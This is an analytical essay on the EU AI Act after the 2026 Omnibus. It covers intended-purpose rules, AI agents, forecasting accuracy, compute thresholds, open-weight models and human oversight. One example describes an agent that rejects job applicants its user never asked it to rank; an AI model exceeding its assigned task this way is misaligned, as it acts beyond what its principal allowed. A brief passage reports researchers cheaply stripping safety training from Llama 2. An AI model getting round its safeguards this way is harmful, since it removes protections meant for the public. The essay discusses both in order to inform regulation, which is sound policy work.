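According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), products covered by the EU's machinery regulation, including industrial robots, are no longer directly subject to the AI Act's requirements. The Commission must add similar requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Robots, which dominated the debate in 2017, are therefore now largely outside the EU's main law on AI.

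A system that was on the market before the new dates has to comply only once its design changes significantly, or by 2030 if public authorities use it. A hiring program launched in November 2027 and left unchanged could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without complying. Products built on language models will benefit less from this exemption because their developers change them often.

The Omnibus also used intended purpose to narrow the definition of a safety component, so that software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. But its ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent does not rely on purpose alone. The ban also covers a general image generator, even if its provider never mentions nudity, when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate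 safeguards.

That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It fits the way general-purpose AI causes harm better than the rules for high-risk systems do, because it depends on what people can easily make the system do. Legislators could extend the same test to other uses, but it works best for harms that are easy to recognise. An official can try to produce a fake nude in five minutes, but finding out whether a chatbot ranks job applicants unfairly takes hundreds of attempts and a view of what is fair.

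### Agents and the supply chain

The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a new annex, as an example of emerging technology. The annex lists codes that bodies certifying AI systems use to specify which kinds of AI they are competent to assess, and it creates no duties for agents.

Agents therefore fall under the general rules, which fit them badly. For example, the owner of a bicycle shop might tell an agent to find a Saturday assistant. The agent writes an advertisement, reads 40 replies, rejects 35 and arranges five interviews. It has now sorted job applicants, which is on the list of high-risk uses, although its provider sold it as a helper for office work and the owner never asked it to rank anyone.

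From December 2027, the owner could count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to document its design, manage its risks and register it, none of which he can do. The Act assumes that somebody chooses a system's use before it starts work, but an agent may enter a regulated area halfway through a task.

The developer is better placed to help, since it could make the agent stop and ask before rejecting an applicant. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate with a business that becomes a provider in this way, unless the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception derives from the escape clause of 2022, and a developer can again use it by adding a sentence to its terms.

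The Omnibus strengthened the supply-chain rules in one respect, by adding fines for companies that fail to cooperate or share the required information. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If OpenAI's own agent treats applicants unfairly, the AI Office can examine the agent and the model together. If a start-up's agent built on the same model does so, a national authority deals with the start-up and the AI Office deals with the model.

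### Adaptation or a patch on the wrong foundation

Gstrein and colleagues give the more favourable account of how the Act dealt with general-purpose AI. They describe the Act as a hybrid, mostly product safety law with some protection of fundamental rights, and as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. The Act does impose duties before anything has gone wrong, but legislators wrote the general-purpose chapter after GPT-3 and finished it after ChatGPT, so "proactive" is generous. It is more accurate to say that the legislators adapted quickly, since only two and a half years passed between the proposal and the deal.

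Boine and Rolnick compare adding general-purpose models to a text built around end uses to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They blame path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions limit later ones. The Commission settled on its approach in the White Paper and kept it in 2021, although GPT-3 had come out in between.

In 2019 nobody had built a business on a general-purpose model, so the German experts and the High-Level Expert Group had little reason to organise a law around one. That excuse was weaker by the time the Commission published its proposal. Less than a month earlier, in March 2021, OpenAI had announced that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Officials could have seen, without predicting anything, that companies were building products on another company's model, and asked who would be able to examine its training data.

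Risk classes based on use may not have been a mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that regulation should focus on uses and their effects, which is almost the reverse of Boine and Rolnick's position. They think rules for models have to ignore the details that make a particular use dangerous. The same model can produce a children's story, a contract and a list of job applicants, and hardly any useful rule covers all three.

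The argument for regulating AI by intended use is convincing for hiring, where the harm depends on the employer, the job and the applicants. It is much less convincing for pathogens or cyberattacks, because people who want to do serious damage will not comply with rules for users, and the police may find them too late. The developer can make the model refuse, protect its weights from theft and decline to release it, so at least part of the law has to apply to the model.

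The Act now has rules for both intended uses and general-purpose models, which is better than either the Commission's proposal or rules for models alone. But the concept of intended purpose has aged badly. It lets the provider's own description determine how strictly the law treats a system. That was tolerable when a tumour detector could only detect tumours, but the provider of a general chatbot gains by describing it vaguely. The test of foreseeable results in the new ban on sexual images would have been a better starting point for general-purpose systems. Product safety law already contained something similar, since manufacturers have long had to consider foreseeable misuse.

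The argument between these readings is lopsided for now because the two parts of the Act are at different stages. Officials can already question and fine developers of general-purpose models, whose duties were drafted last. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the Act's starting point, do not yet apply to employers or banks.

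## How reliable forecasts about AI and its regulation have been

Hardly anyone foresaw language models, so the fact that European officials missed them is weak evidence of bad judgment. A fairer test is to compare the officials with the researchers who were building AI and with people who make forecasts regularly. Both groups have made forecasts with dates and probabilities, and enough time has passed to check some of those forecasts.

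### What AI researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They ran it in May and June 2016, as Delvaux was presenting her draft on robots. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the topic, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to answer.

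The survey covered 32 tasks, and each researcher answered for some of them. For each task, Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast. If the researchers judged well, AI should achieve about half of the tasks before their forecast years and half after.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance | What happened |
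|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Robots were still much slower |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models could do this for most widely spoken languages by about 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did it in 2021 |
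| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | ChatGPT could often do it by 2023 |
| Drive a lorry better than a person | 2027 | Open; driverless lorries began carrying goods in Texas in 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best student had scored 90 |

"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", a survey of machine learning researchers, came out in May 2017, three months after the European Parliament's vote on robotics, so only later European texts could have used it. Their forecasts were a few years too late for language tasks, about 25 years too late for the Putnam mathematics competition and too early for folding laundry. The researchers did better than MEPs in one respect, since they expected machines to write essays and answer open-ended questions within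 about ten years.

On jobs, the researchers made much the same mistake as the MEPs. Depending on where they had studied, they expected machines to be able to replace lorry drivers in 10 to 13 years, shop assistants in 10 to 20, and AI researchers like themselves in 80 to 124. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still chose what to build.

The survey also divided AI into separate tasks, as the Commission did in 2018. It had separate questions on when a machine would write an essay and when a machine would write a program, but none on when one machine would do both. The nearest question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Other respondents, given a nearly identical question about automating every occupation, answered 122 years.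 Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

Forecasts in later surveys have changed quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. An official who had planned around either of the 2022 dates would have had to plan again a year later.

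### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger test in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" spent four months answering questions about threats to humanity, including AI, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other with good arguments. Most superforecasters qualify by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics funded by an American intelligence agency. The participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

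The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* scores the tournament on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The AI results are the most surprising. Superforecasters had given a 7.2% chance to the result that models achieved on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and experts had given it 25%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, the average probability given to what happened was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts.

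The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, it would have been almost impossible for a good forecaster to get all of them so wrong. The improvement was already visible at the time, because GPT-3 had been available for two years.

European forecasts about AI underestimated how fast software would improve, but they were too optimistic about things that someone has to build, install and pay for, such as self-driving cars in Europe. Experts were also too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

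Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

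The Institute also found no link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their views on the long-term danger of AI and other threats, so short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

### What experts expect now

Since June 2025 the Institute has surveyed a panel of leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The experts expected faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

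Forecasts differed only slightly between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This suggests that asking more engineers would not have prevented European officials' mistakes. Disagreement between individual experts was much larger and accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Two officials who each consult one expert may therefore get very different answers.

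Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The median expert also expected global private investment in AI to reach $260 billion a year by 2030. Stanford's annual survey put American private investment alone at $285.9 billion in 2025, though the two figures may not count exactly the same deals.

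The panel has since raised its expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, forecasters estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

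In the same survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050 if it comes this century, and the median superforecaster by 2047. To qualify, an AI system must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation where AI falls short would delay the date, so AI could bring enormous changes long before 2050 even if the forecast is right. The same forecasters have often expected advances in software later than they came, which is a reason to think the date is too late rather than too early.

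### Forecasts of law and politics

Much less evidence exists on how well people predict regulation. A few questions about the EU appeared on public forecasting sites, which combine probabilities entered by volunteers.

The Metaculus question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* shows how hard it can be to define a legal outcome. The 26 people who answered put the chance at 25%, and the site recorded the answer as yes, presumably because of the Parliament's 2017 robotics vote. But MEPs had only asked the Commission to consider such a status, so anyone who had correctly expected robots to remain without legal personality would have lost points.

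The questions on the AI Act were mostly about dates:

- In Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), which opened on 3 June 2023, 33 people gave a 62% chance that MEPs would agree their position before 16 June. They did so on 14 June.
- In Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), 40 people gave a 16% chance that the Act would appear in the EU's official journal before 25 May 2024. It appeared on 12 July.
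- PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, invited estimates of the date. The final estimate was 30 May 2024, and the Council gave its approval on 21 May.

These are good results, but over short periods. The last estimate came after Parliament had approved the text, when only a formality was left.

*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) is the most relevant question for foresight. Its final forecast was 99%, and the answer was yes. But the question opened in October 2023, four months after MEPs had voted for such rules. It would have tested foresight if it had been asked in April 2021, when the Commission's proposal contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models.

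Experts have also tried to predict what governments will do. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count toward the forecast because the models were already public.

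Legal deadlines are forecasts too, since they assume that standards, officials and companies will be ready. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the Act. By June 2026 only nine of the 27 had fully done so, according to Forkast. The last of the main rules will now apply in August 2028, a year later than planned. EU legislators therefore misjudged their own administration, even though they had far better information about it than about AI.

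### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to steer. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which of its effects need changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In 2018, for example, the EU could have required developers who trained models on web pages to record which pages they copied and whose objections they had received. This would have cost most companies little, but it would have been hard to convince officials that text collections mattered. By 2026 the reasons for such a rule were obvious, but developers had already trained models on billions of pages.

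Late intervention can still work, as when Italy's order of March 2023 made OpenAI change ChatGPT within about four weeks. However, removing personal data from the model itself is harder than adding a form or an age check.

Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse, and his advice applies to laws as well as technologies. The EU's database right survived two unfavourable reviews, which shows that a bad early rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology adopted early.

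A related difficulty is the "pacing problem", in which legislation takes years while software changes in months. Not everyone accepts that this makes regulation inherently late. One expert quoted in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) argued that laws set out a society's values and technology has to adapt to them. That argument is reasonable for a ban on deceiving people, which works for any chatbot, but it helps less with a rule that depends on what kind of product a chatbot is.

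### Methods for preparing without predicting

Foresight specialists usually do not try to predict one future. They prepare for several.

In scenario planning, officials describe a few plausible futures and work out what they would do in each. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which generals prepare for a war without agreeing how likely it is. They recommend choosing in advance the events that should make officials revise their plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research. This only helps if officials also decide beforehand what will change, because otherwise they will have to start the debate from the beginning when the event happens.

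Review clauses require legislators or officials to look at a law again by a certain date. Under the AI Act, the Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. This review would catch a missing item, such as a new use in schools, but it is less suited to catching a wrong assumption behind the lists, because officials who review a list tend to ask what to add to it.

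The Commission is also considering making companies forecast when their future models might pass the highest level of risk. It has discussed the proposal with the companies that signed the Code of Practice, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. These estimates would be useful because developers know more than anyone about their next models. But a company that predicts danger invites scrutiny, so it has an incentive to name a late date. Comparing the estimates with what happened, year after year, would show which companies were doing this.

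### The Delphi study of European AI governance

In a **Delphi study**, experts anonymously answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds, so they can change their minds without embarrassment. A "policy Delphi" is used to find disagreements and options instead of one agreed forecast.

Ojanen and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. They invited 203 people and got answers from 29, of whom 22 took part in the first round and 19 in the second. Most were academics, people from think tanks and campaign groups, or officials of the Commission and Parliament. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one the second. The researchers also let new people join in the second round and gave them only general findings from the first. This brought in more views but meant the experts did not really revise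 their own answers.

In the first round, 81% of the experts thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86% thought strong global institutions for AI by 2030 were desirable, only 28% thought them likely, an example of what Ojanen and colleagues call a gap between desirability and probability.

About a third of the experts thought the AI Act's risk classes would cope with general-purpose models, a quarter did not, and the rest were undecided. They ranked money and staff for enforcement as the most important way to keep the Act useful as technology changes, followed by regular amendments. A technology-neutral definition of AI ranked lower, and supervised test environments for companies ranked last. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry's own standards and codes.

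Ojanen and colleagues conclude that future-proof regulation depends more on enforcement than on the scope or details of the law. The slow naming of national authorities supports this conclusion. But their panel included five officials and almost nobody from industry, so it was likely to value enforcement, and the AI Act is a counterexample. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover a general-purpose model whose developer named no purpose for it, and legislators had to change the scope of the law before any enforcement budget could help.

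Nobody can score these answers the way they can score the tournament's, because "likely" on a five-point scale has no exact meaning. The study is better evidence of what people in Brussels worried about in 2024 than of what will happen.

### Training computation as a measure of danger

Some assumptions in today's rules could fail as "intended purpose" did. For example, the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations depends on the assumption that training a dangerous model will continue to take a huge amount of computation.

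There is good evidence that models trained with more computation tend to be better. Companies have usually made their best models by training them with more computation than earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computation among the few inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of chips.

However, the link between computing power and capability is weakening. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training its base model took only about a third of the computation set as the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper every year, so more and more ordinary models will exceed the threshold. Ojanen and colleagues warn that rules on computing power could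 quickly become obsolete if models become more efficient. Wang and colleagues recommend using such technical measures sparingly, after comparing them with the alternatives.

This assumption should be easier to correct than "intended purpose" was, because the Commission can change the computation threshold or designate a model below it without a new law. But it has to notice a model before designating it, and a small developer whose dangerous model is below the threshold would have no duty to report it on the basis of computation.

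### One identifiable provider

The AI Act, the product liability rules and the Code of Practice all assume that someone can identify the company responsible for a model. This is usually true for the strongest models, because only a few companies can afford to build them and most run them on their own servers. The American order of June 2026 could work because one company controlled access to both models.

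Wang and colleagues explain that when a developer publishes a model's weights, someone can adapt the model without knowing how it was built, and the developer need not know about it. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model remained just as capable. People who do this use too little computation to count as the model's developer under the Commission's guidelines. Meta has duties for the original model, but the AI Office cannot easily find anyone responsible for the dangerous version.

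Banning open models would restore the assumption, but it would have a serious drawback. Universities, small companies and public authorities use these models to avoid depending on a few American suppliers, which is one of the EU's own aims. A narrower option is to require the developer, as the last company that regulators can identify, to test before publishing the weights how dangerous the model becomes once somebody has removed its safeguards.

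### A person who checks each decision

European law relies heavily on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Under the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits and overrule or stop them. The Act also calls for awareness of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much.

Awareness may not be enough to keep people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany published an experiment in which 27 radiologists, who knew they were responsible for the result, classified mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time when it was wrong.

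Human oversight can work when people concentrate on the cases that need it. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk image, and two read each high-risk one. They found at least as many cancers as under the usual system, with 44% fewer readings.

AI agents take so many small steps that it is harder to check them all. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each step in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in more than two-fifths. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving steps to watching for problems, which is probably better oversight than routinely approving every step. But it requires someone who can recognise problems, and a law that measured oversight by counting approvals would favour the method that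 is probably worse.

### Preparing for harm that rules do not prevent

These assumptions all concern controlling AI at its source or at the moment of decision. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that the most neglected defence against AI risks is society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want governments to reform their institutions.

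This approach does not depend on predicting which model will cause the harm. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer against a cyberattack, whether the attacker used a model above the threshold, below it or none at all. In the Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The forecasters most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Backups, manual controls and quick repairs would limit the damage in both cases.

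Resilience also shifts the burden from the companies that create a risk to the people exposed to it. A pensioner who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice can't afford the fraud defences that a large bank can. Resilience also requires competent institutions, which have been slow to appear under the AI Act, and it offers little protection against a catastrophe too large to recover from. The same experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Nobody can check those estimates, but even 2% is too high to rely on recovery alone.

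Resilience also does not help someone whom a hiring tool has wrongly rejected. She needs the employer to reconsider, so a rule has to apply to the employer.
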